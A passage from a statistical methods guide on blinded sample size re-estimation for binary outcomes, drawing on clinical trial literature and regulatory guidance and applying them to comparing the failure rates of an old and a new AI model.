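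In a hospital trial, each additional look requires someone to clean the data, brief a committee and perhaps negotiate a new budget. In an AI evaluation, a script can count the failures with almost no effort, and the larger danger is an improvised schedule. Testers who check whenever they like, and stop when the recalculated sample size looks small enough, will tend to stop after a chance cluster of failures. Requiring a minimum number of failures before any decision to stop guards against this.

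### When the new size exceeds the budget

Suppose the testers can run at most 1,500 prompts per arm. The formula in step 6 then gives a total of 3,000, and the study continues to that cap. If the old model fails on 1.93% of prompts and the new one fails at half that rate, the power at that size is about 60%.

The guides differ on what to do when the estimated sample size exceeds the maximum. PANDA lists "increase to the cap" among its example rules, while *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* reports that in practice investigators usually stop recruiting. Either choice can be right, but the testers should know what they would give up by making it.

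If the testers stop now, they save about 2,450 prompts and give up a comparison that had a 40% chance of missing a real halving of the failure rate. But 8 failures are weak evidence for stopping. If the pooled rate were about 2.3%, a cap of 1,500 per arm would be enough for 80% power, and a pilot would still produce 8 or fewer failures about 11% of the time. When prompts are cheap, the testers would do better to run several hundred more and count again before abandoning the study. The case for stopping early is stronger when a trial exposes patients to risk, because they would be taking that risk for a result that may well be inconclusive.

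If the testers instead accept 60% power, their result will be fragile. With 1,500 prompts per arm and true failure rates of 2% and 1%, they would expect 30 failures against 15, which gives a p-value of 0.024. Moving a single failure from one arm to the other makes it 29 against 16, and the p-value rises to 0.051. The confidence interval for the difference will extend about 0.85 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which may still be useful to a developer who has to make a decision anyway.

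The testers can also change the question. They could target a reduction of about 60%, which 1,500 prompts per arm can detect with 80% power, if a smaller improvement wouldn't affect their decision. They could raise the two-sided false-positive rate from 5% to 10%, which brings the power to detect a 50% reduction to about 72%. Or they could drop the comparison and only estimate the failure rate. They have to announce the change before they see which model produced the failures, giving the reason and stating the old target next to the new one. Otherwise, a test that switched from a 50% to a 60% reduction would look as well-powered as the original plan, even though it could no longer reliably detect the effect the developer first cared about.

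PANDA warns that a blinded increase in sample size may spend more money and enroll more patients to test a treatment that doesn't work, because the pooled rate doesn't show whether the treatment works.

### The pooled rate or the control arm's rate

The testers could count failures in the old model alone instead of splitting the pooled rate. This gives the baseline rate directly, without relying on the planner's assumption about the new model.

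*The Effect of Sample Size Re-estimation on Type I Error Rates* (Cong, 2016) applies both methods to a trial that expects a 60% cure rate in the control group and aims to detect a 1.25-fold improvement. The initial size is 120 patients per arm, for 80% power with a one-sided test at 5%. Halfway through, 63 of 120 patients are cured, including 29 of the 60 in the control group. The pooled cure rate is 52.5%. Assuming the planned 1.25-fold improvement, this implies rates of 46.7% in the control group and 58.3% in the treatment group, so the trial needs 226 patients per arm. Using the control group's observed rate of 48.3% instead gives 209 per arm. The pooled method gives a larger size because the observed improvement is only 1.17-fold, which puts its estimate of the control rate below the observed rate.

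The gap widens when the effect is far from what the planner assumed. PANDA re-examines RATPAC, a British trial of a bedside blood test for patients with a suspected heart attack. The researchers assumed that the hospital would successfully discharge 50% of the control group, and they wanted to detect a 5-point increase, which required 3,130 patients. After 1,410 patients, the control rate was 15.2% and the pooled rate was 22.6%. The two-proportion formula gives a total of about 1,830 patients from the control rate, and about 2,200 from the pooled rate after splitting it into two arm rates 5 points apart. PANDA instead uses the pooled rate in place of the control rate, which gives about 2,360. The pooled rate overstates the need because the new test was far better than the researchers had assumed. Still, even the highest of these figures is much closer to the right size than 3,130.

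For the two models, the control arm's rate would be less precise because it is based only on the old model's failures. A difference of one failure would change the new size by more than 400 prompts per arm, from about 2,560 if 5 of the 8 failures came from the old model to about 2,130 if 6 did.

Using the control arm's rate also breaks the blinding, because anyone who knows that 5 of the 8 failures came from the old model knows that the new model had 3. In 2013 guidance quoted by PANDA, the FDA accepts sample sizes based on the control arm's rate without statistical adjustment, but only if the whole trial's blinding is beyond doubt. It adds that this is difficult because someone has to identify the control patients. For most studies, the pooled rate is the better choice. The control arm's rate is worth using when the effect is very uncertain, there are many events, and someone outside the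 study can do the count and pass on only the new sample size.

### Software

Two packages for the statistical language R cover yes-or-no outcomes. Before the study starts, a planner can use them to see how a re-estimation rule would behave at different true rates.

The *blindrecalc* package, by Baumann and colleagues, handles the chi-squared test for superiority, the Farrington-Manning test (a standard test for non-inferiority when the margin is a difference), and t-tests for measured outcomes. For each true pooled rate, it calculates the power, the false-positive rate and the distribution of final sizes, with or without re-estimation. It can also find a stricter significance level if the ordinary one gives too many false positives. It calculates these results exactly for yes-or-no outcomes, by adding up the probabilities of all possible counts, and uses simulation for measured outcomes.

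Homma's package *bbssr* offers five tests for yes-or-no outcomes: the chi-squared test, Fisher's exact test, a less conservative variant of Fisher's test, and two exact tests that don't condition on the total number of events, Boschloo's test and the Z-pooled test. These last two are most useful in small trials. The package also compares restricted, unrestricted and weighted designs. The weighted design averages the recalculated size over the possible interim results.

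Both packages hold the absolute difference fixed, so neither can run the two-model example in which the effect is a halving of the failure rate. *Sample size calculation and blinded sample size recalculation in clinical trials* (Pobiruchin and Kieser, 2013) covers the case where the planner measures the effect as a ratio of rates. A planner can also write a short script that computes the probability of each possible count in the pilot, from 0 to 552, and the final sample size it leads to. Averaging over the counts then gives the expected size and the approximate power. The figures for early and late looks at a 2% baseline come from this kind of calculation.

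### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is probably to look at the data too early, after a fixed share of the planned sample, without checking how many events that share contains. A related mistake is to put the pooled rate into the formula as if it were the baseline rate. In the two-model study, this would make the recalculated sample size a third too large.

If a pilot contains no events, the pooled rate is 0% and the formula divides by zero. When the old model fails on 0.5% of prompts and the new one on half as many, this will happen in about one in eight pilots of 552 prompts. Some analysts add half an event to avoid the zero, which gives a size of about 39,000 per arm, but that number comes from the added half event, not the data. An upper limit is a better basis for the calculation. When $N$ observations contain no events, the 95% upper limit for the rate is about $3/N$, here 0.54%.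 Even at that rate, the study would need about 6,460 prompts per arm. The testers can compare this minimum with their budget and decide whether to continue to a second look or change the question.

Unfinished observations can also distort the rate. Suppose the testers have collected 552 answers, but the judge has reviewed only 452 of them and found 8 failures. Dividing by 552 counts the 100 unreviewed answers as harmless and gives a sample size of 2,400 per arm. Dividing by 452 gives a pooled rate of 1.77% and a sample size of about 1,960 per arm, but this is right only if the unreviewed answers resemble the rest. If the judge has put off the doubtful cases, the unreviewed answers probably have a higher failure rate, and the testers should wait until the review is complete.

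In trials the delay comes from follow-up. A patient who joined last week has had little time to develop an infection, so counting them as infection-free makes the rate look too low. Dropping recent patients who are still waiting, but keeping those who already have an infection, makes it look too high. Investigators should count both events and total patients only among those who joined early enough to have finished follow-up. The protocol in *Effects of music medicine on anxiety among primigravida mothers of preterm neonates* takes this approach for CalM MOM, a trial of music for anxious mothers of premature babies. The interim look takes place when half of the planned 198 participants have completed their day 7 assessment, not when half have enrolled.

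## What the interim look does to false positives and to the estimate

A blinded re-estimation ends with an ordinary test at the usual significance level, even though the testers chose the sample size partway through. They can do this because they chose it using a pooled count, which contains no information about which model is ahead when the two are equally safe. If testers can see which model is ahead and choose the remaining sample size based on that, they can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to as much as 11%, according to *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials*.

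### Why the pooled count gives nothing away

Suppose the two models are equally safe, so that the choice of model has no effect on whether an answer is harmful. The testers assigned prompts to models at random, so they might as well have collected 552 verdicts first and then dealt out 276 "old model" labels and 276 "new model" labels afterwards. If 8 of the verdicts are failures, the number that land on the old model follows the hypergeometric distribution:

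$$P(K_1=k\mid T_1=8)=\frac{\binom{276}{k}\binom{276}{8-k}}{\binom{552}{8}}$$

$T_1$ is the total number of failures in the pilot, and $K_1$ is the number that came from the old model. The true failure rate doesn't appear in the formula. Eight failures split evenly between the two models about 28% of the time, and all eight fall on the same model about 0.7% of the time. These probabilities stay the same whether the testers go on to run 500 more prompts or 5,000, because that decision depends only on the total. The same reasoning applies to the second stage, with its own total $T_2$.

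The false-positive rate of the whole study is therefore a weighted average:

$$P(\text{reject})=\sum_{t_1}\sum_{t_2}P(T_1=t_1)\;P(T_2=t_2\mid t_1)\;P(\text{reject}\mid t_1,t_2)$$

The re-estimation rule affects only the middle factor, by setting the size of the second stage. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time for every pair of totals, its average rejection rate is also at most 5%, whatever rule the testers use.

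### A test that stays exact

In a randomization test, the analyst keeps the verdicts fixed, reassigns the group labels in every possible way, and calculates how often the failures split at least as unevenly as they did in the study. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is Fisher's exact test. Posch and Proschan (2012), in *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, show that such a test remains valid after any change based on pooled data, provided that the treatment does not affect any of the data used to decide on the change.

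The analyst should shuffle the treatment labels separately within each stage, because investigators often know how many patients each arm has at the interim look. Posch and Proschan give an example of a tiny trial with three patients per arm and a one-sided test at 5%. The first three patients all have events, and the investigators know that all three are controls. If none of the three treated patients has an event, the trial will reach a p-value of 0.05, so the investigators keep the planned size. If only one of the three controls had had an event, the planned trial could not have succeeded, and they would have enlarged it. Choosing the sample size this way raises the false-positive rate of the unstratified exact test. A test stratified by stage prevents this, because the first stage contains only controls and shuffling their labels changes nothing.

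When the arms are the same size within each stage, as in the two-model study, stratifying by stage changes very little. With 8 failures in the pilot and 64 afterwards, the old model's total number of failures has a standard deviation of 4.2 whether or not the analyst separates the stages.

Fisher's exact test is more conservative than the chi-squared test, so it needs a larger sample. A final result of 48 failures against 24, with 2,400 prompts per arm, has a p-value of about 0.006 on Fisher's test and 0.004 on the chi-squared test. To keep 80% power when the true rates are 2% and 1%, the testers would need about 2,510 prompts per arm for Fisher's test, 8% more than the 2,320 for the chi-squared test.

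### The ordinary chi-squared test

The chi-squared test approximates the split of failures between the two models with a smooth normal curve, but failures come in whole numbers. Its false-positive rate therefore jumps up and down as the total number of failures changes. The table gives the rate for several totals, assuming that failures are rare and each is equally likely to come from either model.

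| Total failures | Mildest split that gives p < 0.05 | Chance of such a split or worse when the models are equally safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.1% |
| 16 | 12 to 4 | 7.7% |
| 17 | 13 to 4 | 4.9% |
| 70 | 44 to 26 | 4.1% |
| 71 | 44 to 27 | 5.7% |

The false-positive rate depends on the total number of failures. In a study of fixed size, that total varies by chance, so the high and low rates largely cancel out. With 552 prompts per arm and an expected total of 16 failures, the false-positive rate averaged over all possible totals is about 4.9%. Re-estimation changes how often each total occurs, so it can move this average slightly, but it doesn't favor totals with high false-positive rates unless someone designs it to. An event-driven design can favor such a total by accident. A study that always stops at the 71st failure has a false-positive rate of nearly 6%, compared with about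 4% for one that stops at the 70th.

Friede and Kieser (2004), in *Sample size recalculation for binary data in internal pilot study designs*, calculated the level of the chi-squared test analytically for equal and unequal arms. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary, the test can exceed its nominal level even in a study of fixed size, and recalculating the sample size barely changes the actual level. Most of the excess therefore comes from the test, so a planner who accepts the chi-squared test in a fixed design has little reason to reject it in a re-estimated one.

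A planner who needs a strict guarantee on the false positive rate can run the same test at a slightly lower nominal level. Baumann and colleagues do this for their trial with a 20-point difference, a one-sided level of 0.025 and an internal pilot of 62 patients. For a given nominal level and pooled rate, the program calculates the false positive rate by adding up the probabilities, if the arms were equal, of all the counts that would lead to rejection. It repeats this for pooled rates from 10% to 90% in one-point steps and finds the highest false positive rate. The adjusted level is 0.0232, the largest nominal level (to the nearest 0.0001) that keeps this maximum at or below 0.025.

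This means rejecting when the test statistic exceeds about 1.99 instead of 1.96. The stricter threshold requires about 2% more patients for the same power, a much smaller increase than switching to Fisher's test requires in the two-model study. But 0.0232 applies only to that design. A planner who expects failure rates near 2% has to extend the grid of pooled rates down to that range, where the counts are small and the jumps are larger. The planner also has to repeat the calculation with the actual re-estimation rule, including any floor and cap.

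This search works because a pooled rate must lie between 0 and 1. A variance has no upper limit, so for measured outcomes the program can't check every possible value. Baumann and colleagues describe an alternative in which the analyst calculates a confidence interval for the variance at the interim look and controls the false-positive rate only for variances in that interval. If the interval has a 0.1% chance of missing the true variance, the analyst subtracts that 0.1% from the permitted false-positive rate.

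### What happens in large samples

Xu and colleagues prove that the ordinary test's false positive rate approaches its nominal level as the sample size grows, for a broad class of outcomes that includes yes-or-no outcomes. An earlier proof by Govindarajulu (2003) assumed that the two arms have equal variances and that the variance doesn't depend on the mean. Yes-or-no outcomes violate the second assumption because their variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the mean.

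The theorem of Xu and colleagues assumes that the pilot and the required sample size both grow without limit, with the pilot always smaller by at least some fixed proportion. It also assumes that the sample-size formula is smooth near the true nuisance value and that the pilot's estimate converges to that value. The final size may depend only on pilot data, and the recalculated size must not be so erratic that its average becomes infinite.

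Under these conditions, the ratio of the final size to the required size converges to one. A study whose size hardly varies behaves like one whose size was fixed from the start, so the usual normal approximation holds. This step does not require blinding, and the size could even depend on pilot data separated by arm, as long as it settles on a fixed target. The independence argument works at any sample size but requires a randomization test and an interim look at pooled data.

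The condition on erratic sizes fails for the two models when the effect to detect is fixed as a halving of the failure rate. A pilot always has some chance of recording no failures, which would make the recalculated size infinite, so the average size is infinite too. Capping the size or requiring a minimum number of failures removes the problem.

Xu and colleagues used continuous and count outcomes in their main simulations, so the results test the theorem only indirectly for yes-or-no outcomes. They simulated 100,000 studies per setting at a one-sided nominal level of 2.5%. The table gives the actual levels without outliers for the standard blinded method and for a method that estimates the nuisance parameters from data separated by arm.

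| Pilot size per arm | Continuous, blinded | Continuous, unblinded | Count, blinded | Count, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.45% | 2.68% | 2.51% | 2.67% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 2.71% | 2.49% | 2.57% |
| 50 | 2.49% | 2.69% | 2.54% | 2.59% |

Simulation error is about 0.05 percentage points, so the blinded levels are close to nominal even with tiny pilots. The unblinded levels are slightly high, and for continuous outcomes the excess is too large and consistent to be chance. The excess is small because the method uses the arm labels only to estimate the spread, not the difference.

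*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* simulates trials with a yes-or-no outcome. Every patient takes two diagnostic tests, and only patients whose results disagree are randomly assigned to treatment based on one test or the other. The outcome is whether treatment succeeds. The researchers ran 10,000 trials in each scenario. In their main set of 144 scenarios, the false-positive rate of the re-estimated design rose above the range expected from simulation error in only one, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. This is reassuring for common events, but the scenarios are based on a worked example with success rates of 58% and 48%, so they provide little evidence about failure rates of 1% or 2%.

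### Non-inferiority tests

The independence argument starts from equally safe models. In a non-inferiority study, the arms differ by the margin even when the hypothesis under test is true. The pooled rate then carries some information about the observed difference. With equal arms, the correlation between the two is

$$\frac{p_E(1-p_E)-p_C(1-p_C)}{p_E(1-p_E)+p_C(1-p_C)}$$

which is zero only if the variances match. If the old model fails on 8% of prompts and the new one on 10%, the correlation is 0.10. With the same 2-point margin and a baseline of 1%, the rates are 1% and 3% and the correlation is 0.49.

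A positive correlation favors the new model. When the new model has a lucky pilot, the pooled rate tends to be low. If the margin is fixed as a difference, a low pooled rate leads to a smaller study, so the lucky pilot makes up more of the final data. An unlucky pilot tends to lead to a larger study, where it makes up less of the data. At rates of 1% and 3%, a first-order calculation suggests that this raises the one-sided false positive rate from 2.5% to about 2.8%.

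That increase is small, and published calculations for yes-or-no outcomes are consistent with it. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2007 finding by Friede and others that the Farrington-Manning test's false positive rate can exceed its nominal level in a fixed design, but that blinded re-estimation generally doesn't raise it further. For continuous outcomes, Baumann and colleagues report that the excess can be large enough to need correction, particularly when investigators look too early. A developer with rare failures and an absolute margin should therefore calculate the false positive rate for the planned design before relying on the general finding.

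Small pilots can also inflate the false positive rate in ordinary superiority studies. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* says that blinded re-estimation usually has a negligible effect on this rate when the sample is relatively large, but warns that inflation can still occur. When failures are rare, a sample with many prompts counts as large only if it also contains many failures.

### When another measurement reveals the arms

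Investigators usually see more than the primary outcome. They may also have laboratory results, side effects or, in an AI evaluation, the full text of the answers. If the treatment affects any of these, someone can use it to guess which arm each observation came from.

*Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* (Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr, 2015) calculates how much harm this could do. It considers a trial in which the treatment has no effect on the primary outcome but affects a second one. For each patient, an investigator uses the second outcome to calculate the probability that the patient received the treatment. The investigator combines these probabilities with the primary outcomes to estimate the difference between the arms without opening the treatment codes, then chooses the sample size that makes a false positive most likely.

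When the second outcome has a treatment effect and correlates perfectly with the first, the false positive rate of a test with a nominal one-sided level of 2.5% can rise to 6.2%, the same as in a fully unblinded trial. The two outcomes don't have to be correlated for this to happen, because a large enough effect on the second outcome reveals which treatment each patient received. Small randomization blocks make treatments easier to guess for anyone who knows the block size. In a block of two, identifying one patient's treatment also identifies the other's.

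Their medical example is fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug that lowers the count of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. They assume average counts of 1.8 billion cells per liter with placebo and 0.55 billion with the drug, with a standard deviation of 0.31 billion. Someone who guessed a patient's arm from this count alone would be right about 98% of the time. In a trial with an interim look after 400 patients, the worst-case false positive rate is between 5.4% and 5.9%. Restricting the second stage to between 200 and 1,600 patients lowers it to about 3.5%.

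These are upper bounds for an investigator who is trying to cheat, and Żebrowska and colleagues don't claim that real trials reach them. They explicitly don't dispute the standard method, which uses only the pooled primary outcome. For the two models, answer length could play the role of the lymphocyte count. If the new model's answers are on average two standard deviations longer, a guess about which model wrote an answer, based on length alone, is right 84% of the time. Testers who read the answers before settling the sample size are therefore less blind than testers who receive only a count of failures.

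Posch and Proschan point out that a summary statistic can reveal the direction of the treatment effect without identifying any patient, as the correlation between drug level and an outcome does when calculated across the whole trial. They also warn against enlarging a trial on the grounds that many patients have stopped taking their medicine, since the treatment may affect how many stop.

### Changes without a fixed rule

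Żebrowska and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate is safe only under a binding rule that the investigators write in advance and can apply mechanically. Posch and Proschan's result covers unplanned changes too, but under different assumptions. It relies on a randomization test and on a decision that uses no data affected by the treatment, whereas Żebrowska and colleagues ask what happens when investigators use the ordinary test and may have seen other data.

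Testers who see only the total can still manipulate the chi-squared test. They could run prompts until they had 16 failures, which gives a false-positive rate of 7.7%. The exact test prevents this only if the testers commit to it beforehand. Otherwise they could keep the chi-squared test if the total is favorable, and switch to the exact test and a new sample size if it isn't. Posch and Proschan describe this loophole and consider the possible damage tiny in a large trial, where the two tests are almost the same.

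After an unplanned change to the sample size, nobody can calculate the actual false-positive rate. As Żebrowska and colleagues explain, the rate depends on the sample sizes the investigators would have chosen if the interim data had been different, and without a rule there is no record of those sizes.

The conclusion can also become weaker. Posch and Proschan imagine an investigator who looks at deaths, serious AIDS events and blood levels of the study drug, then picks one of the first two as the primary outcome. A significant randomization test shows only that the treatment affected at least one of the three. That result is useless because everyone already knew the treatment affected the drug level.

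### Recovering the arm rates: Shih and Zhao's design

The design by Shih and Zhao, which Guo criticized for revealing the treatment difference, weakens the independence argument on purpose. If the new model gets 70% of the prompts in the first of two equal random strata and 30% in the second, and the strata have pooled failure rates of $q_1$ and $q_2$, the rates for the models are

$$p_E=\frac{0.7\,q_1-0.3\,q_2}{0.4},\qquad p_C=\frac{0.7\,q_2-0.3\,q_1}{0.4}$$

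The estimated difference between the models is $(q_1-q_2)/0.4$. Dividing by 0.4 magnifies the noise, so this estimate has a standard error 2.5 times that of an ordinary unblinded comparison. With 8 failures in 552 prompts, the estimate is practically useless. If 5 failures fall in the first stratum and 3 in the second, the formulas give failure rates of 2.4% for the new model and 0.5% for the old one. If 3 fall in the first and 5 in the second, the two rates swap. A split of 2 and 6 gives the new model a negative failure rate.

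Even an estimate this noisy can in principle affect the test. When the models are equally safe, its correlation with the true observed difference is 0.4, compared with zero for a simple pooled count and one for full unblinding. Suppose the testers use it to choose the most favorable sample size, without limits, and then run a test that ignores the strata. Applying the calculation that Żebrowska and colleagues use for a second outcome gives a worst-case false positive rate of about 3.5%, compared with the nominal 2.5%. A fixed rule that uses the recovered rates only to update the sample size would do less harm.

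The analyst can restore the protection in the final analysis by reshuffling the labels only within each stratum and stage. The independence argument then holds, because the split within each stratum is still random. But a 70-to-30 split within strata is less efficient than an equal one, and testers who use it throughout need about 19% more prompts for the same power.

Guo's objection that the design reveals the difference is stronger when events are common and the trial is large, because the recovered rates are then accurate. When events are rare, the design reveals little about the difference, but it is also less useful.

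Counting the old model's failures directly can also distort the result slightly. When the models are equally safe, the old model's observed failure rate has a correlation of 0.71 with the apparent improvement. A high count for the old model makes the new one look better and also makes the recalculated study smaller, so the chance result carries more weight. If the testers still plan to detect a halving of the failure rate, the probability of falsely declaring the new model safer rises from 2.5% to about 2.8%, by a first-order calculation. The probability of falsely declaring it worse falls by about the same amount, so the two-sided rate hardly changes. Using unblinded rates to choose an outcome as well as a sample size can cause further errors. *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* reports an inflated false-positive rate in simulations of trials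 that choose between outcomes, when unblinded estimates replace blinded ones and the final test is conventional.

### The estimated effect and its interval

Re-estimation can also bias the estimated effect. The final estimate $\hat D$ is an average of the differences in the two stages, $\hat D_1$ and $\hat D_2$, with weight $w=n_1/n$ on the pilot. The second stage is new data, so any bias has to come from a link between the pilot's result and its weight:

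$$E(\hat D)-d=\operatorname{Cov}(w,\hat D_1)$$

Here $d$ is the true difference. If the models are equally safe, the pooled count is uncorrelated with the observed difference and the bias is zero. If they differ, the direction of the bias depends on which effect the planner holds fixed.

When the study is sized to detect a halving of the failure rate, more failures in the pilot lead to a smaller study. The pilot then makes up a larger share of the final data, so a chance excess of failures in it pushes both estimated rates up. Because the recalculated size is about $35/p_0$ per arm, this upward bias is roughly one seventieth of each rate, whatever the size of the pilot. True rates of 2% and 1% would be estimated on average as about 2.03% and 1.01%. The estimated difference is then about 1.4% too large, while the ratio stays close to one half. This bias is negligible, because the standard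 error of the difference is 0.36 percentage points, about 25 times as large.

When the difference is held fixed and the rates are below one half, many failures lead to a larger study, so the bias goes the other way. For true rates of 8% and 4%, the average estimated difference would be about 3.95 points instead of 4. The test-treatment simulations found almost no bias in the difference (median −0.000008), but they used success rates near one half, where the correlation and the effect of the pooled rate on sample size are both close to zero.

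In *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment*, Posch, Klinglmueller and colleagues (2016) prove that, for normally distributed outcomes, the estimated difference is unbiased when the treatment has no effect. Otherwise, the standard rules for reassessing the sample size bias it toward zero. A large first-stage difference between the arms spreads out the pooled data, which increases the estimated variance and leads to a larger second stage. The large difference then gets less weight in the final estimate. A small first-stage difference leads to a smaller second stage and so gets more weight.

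The bias depends mainly on the size of the pilot. For a trial planned to detect a difference of 1, the largest bias found under the standard rule was 0.08 with a pilot of 2 patients per arm and 0.02 with a pilot of 50. Some planners first subtract the variance that the planned effect would add to the pooled data. This adjusted rule had a bias of up to 0.18 with a pilot of 2 patients per arm.

Confidence intervals also lose a little accuracy. Under the standard rule, the coverage of a 95% interval fell short by at most about 2 percentage points with 2 patients per arm and 0.2 points with 50. When the treatment works, the lower limit for its benefit is cautious and the upper limit is slightly too low. The lower limit matters more in most trials because researchers use it to judge whether the treatment does any good.

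Posch and colleagues apply these results to a trial of kava-kava extract for anxiety. The investigators planned for a 5.5-point improvement on an anxiety scale, which required 34 patients per group. In their re-estimation example, the standard deviation at a blinded look after 15 patients per group is 6 instead of the assumed 8, so the standard rule adds only 5 more patients per group. Across all the true effects and standard deviations they considered, the estimate's bias under this rule was at most about 0.2 points, and the 95% interval's coverage was at most half a percentage point too low.

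These reassuring figures depend on the rule used. Posch and colleagues also looked for the blinded rule that would bias the estimate most, and found that with a large true effect it can bias the estimate nearly as much as full unblinding. Even with 32 patients per group in the pilot, its bias could exceed 0.1 for a planned difference of 1. Posch and Proschan note that any adjustment requires knowing which changes the investigators might have made and when, so no correction is available after an unplanned change.

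## Writing the rule in advance and keeping the arms hidden

The protections of a blinded look depend on the testers choosing the re-estimation rule before they count the failures, and on nobody knowing which model the failures came from. Readers can't verify either from the data of a finished study. Testers can show that they chose the rule first by putting it in a dated protocol, and that the arms stayed hidden by recording who could open the results with model labels.

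### What the protocol has to fix

A good protocol leaves nothing to decide at the look except what the count is. In FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), the agency asks for the specific algorithm in advance, in nearly all cases before the trial starts. For a blinded re-estimation, the testers need to write down:

- When the look happens, as a number of judged answers or of failures, and whether there may be another.
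- What counts as a failure, who or what judges it, and how to treat answers still waiting for a verdict. If the judge is a model, the protocol should name the exact version.
- The effect to hold constant. At a pooled rate of 3%, this choice alone decides between 285 and 1,141 prompts per arm.
- The formula, significance level, power and rounding, preferably as a finished script. FDA wants companies to name their software beforehand and, where it is custom-made, to supply enough detail to remove any ambiguity.
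- The floor, the cap, and what happens if the formula asks for more than the cap.
- Who does the count, who can see results by model in the meantime, and what the counter tells everyone else afterwards.
- The final test. Where a regulator demands strict control of false positives, PANDA suggests a lower significance level or a combination test, which merges the results from before and after the look using weights fixed in advance.

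The FDA also asks companies to estimate the design's properties, including its false-positive rate, power, range of sample sizes and bias. For a small AI evaluation, I think a table of final sample sizes and power at four or five possible failure rates is enough.

For the two models, the protocol could read:

> The testers plan 600 answers per model, because the formula gives 552 if the old model fails on 8% of prompts and the new one on 4%. When the judge has marked 276 answers per model, an evaluator outside the test team will count the failures in all 552 answers together, without access to the model labels. If there are fewer than 25, the evaluator will not recalculate the sample size yet and will count again at 1,200 answers per model. To recalculate it, the evaluator will divide failures by judged answers, split this pooled rate so that the new model's rate is half the old model's,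 and run the attached script (two-sided chi-squared test, 5% level, 80% power). The final number per model will be the smallest of 600, 1,200 and 2,500 that covers both the script's result and the answers already collected. If the script's result exceeds 2,500, the testers will stop at 2,500 and report the reduced power. The evaluator will tell the testers only whether to continue, and will keep the counts sealed until the final analysis. The prompts, judge and definition of failure will not change. The final analysis will include every answer and use the same test.

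With 8 failures in the first 552 answers, the evaluator would tell the testers only to continue. At the second count, 36 failures in 2,400 answers would give a sample size of 2,320 per model, which the rule rounds up to 2,500.

### What regulators ask for

In its 2019 guidance, FDA avoids the words "blinded" and "unblinded" because they confuse who knows the treatment assignments with whether the calculation uses them. It calls an analysis *non-comparative* if it ignores the assignments and *comparative* if it separates the groups, even under code names such as A and B. A count of 5 failures for "model A" and 3 for "model B" is comparative even if the reader doesn't know which model is new. In a single-arm trial, every analysis of the outcomes counts as comparative.

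This distinction is useful for AI evaluations, where the testers usually know which model they are querying. Trials in which doctors and patients know the treatments can also use a non-comparative analysis, but FDA warns that it is then harder to ensure that knowledge of the results hasn't affected the decision.

The FDA accepts that non-comparative changes, if adequately specified in advance, have little or no effect on the false-positive rate, though it advises some caution in non-inferiority trials. Comparative changes often raise that rate directly and need special methods. The agency illustrates non-comparative changes with a trial of eliprodil for severe head injury. The investigators didn't know what proportion of placebo patients would fall into each of three categories of recovery, so they planned to update those proportions from pooled data. After doing so, they raised the sample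 size from 400 to 450 patients.

In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines, endorsed a draft on adaptive trials, which FDA published as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). ICH is firmer than FDA was in 2019. It says that sample-size changes based on a nuisance parameter should use blinded data, and that companies should justify the smallest and largest possible sizes in advance. It also says that the rule should be written beforehand, so that outsiders can be more confident that nobody chose the new size from unblinded results. If the change depends on the estimated treatment effect, ICH expects an independent committee to handle the unblinded data.

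The E20 draft also states the European preference for blinded methods. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) released it for comment. ICH guidelines become scientific guidelines in the European system, and companies must take them into account when they apply to sell a drug, according to Bretz, Rantell and Koch in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*. E20 does not have that status yet, and FDA marks its copy "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists only one newly final guideline after the June 2026 ICH meeting, an annex on good clinical practice. Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH adopts a final text of E20.

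Drug companies welcomed the draft ICH E20 guideline but objected to how much justification it requires for an adaptive design. The draft asks for a "clear and compelling justification", including a comparison with non-adaptive alternatives. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the European industry federation EFPIA replies that planners are never certain of their assumptions, and that in many cases companies should have to justify a non-adaptive design too. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that a group of industry statisticians agreed that an adaptive design seems to take much more effort to justify.

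I find this objection persuasive for blinded re-estimation. Fixing the sample size on a guessed event rate is also risky, and the cardiovascular trials, in which three out of five planned rates were too high, suggest that this risk is common. It would be reasonable to ask every planner how much power the study would have if the true rate were half the guess. The objection is weaker for changes based on the treatment effect, which can do more damage.

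EFPIA also criticizes ICH for calling the rule "anticipated", which leaves it unclear whether investigators must follow it or may treat it as one option. ICH wants some flexibility because a committee may discover a safety problem that the rule doesn't account for. Acting on a blinded count of failures requires much less judgment, so I would make the rule binding and require a written reason for any departure.

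### How a pooled rate can give the result away

If the testers use the unrounded formula and announce after the first look that they need 2,400 prompts per arm, anyone who knows the rule can calculate that the pooled failure rate was 1.45%. They can also tell that there were exactly 8 failures, because 7 would have given about 2,750 prompts per arm and 9 about 2,130.

The pooled rate alone doesn't show which model is ahead. But if a developer knows from earlier testing that the old model fails on 2% of such prompts, and the arms are the same size, a pooled rate of 1.45% implies that the new model's rate is near 2 × 1.45% − 2%, or 0.9%. The look is then no longer blind, because the developer can estimate the difference between the arms without seeing the labels.

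With so few failures, that estimate is very imprecise, and the new model's true rate could be anything from zero to nearly twice the old model's. The leak is more serious when events are common. If doctors know that half of untreated patients relapse, and 450 of the first 1,000 patients in a trial have relapsed, the relapse rate in the treated group is about 40%, with a 95% interval from 34% to 46%. Everyone involved can see that the treatment is probably working.

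Knowing the baseline doesn't by itself break the final test, because the total still doesn't show how the failures split between the arms. But people may behave differently once they think they know the answer. A human judge who can recognize the new model's style may become more lenient towards it, or a tester may stop looking for difficult prompts. In trials, FDA worries that investigators will mistake an unreliable early estimate for proof that a treatment doesn't work, and try less hard to keep patients in the study. Statisticians can't correct for such changes afterwards. The test does lose its protection if the developer drops the old model and compares the new one with the known 2%, because the failure count is then the result.

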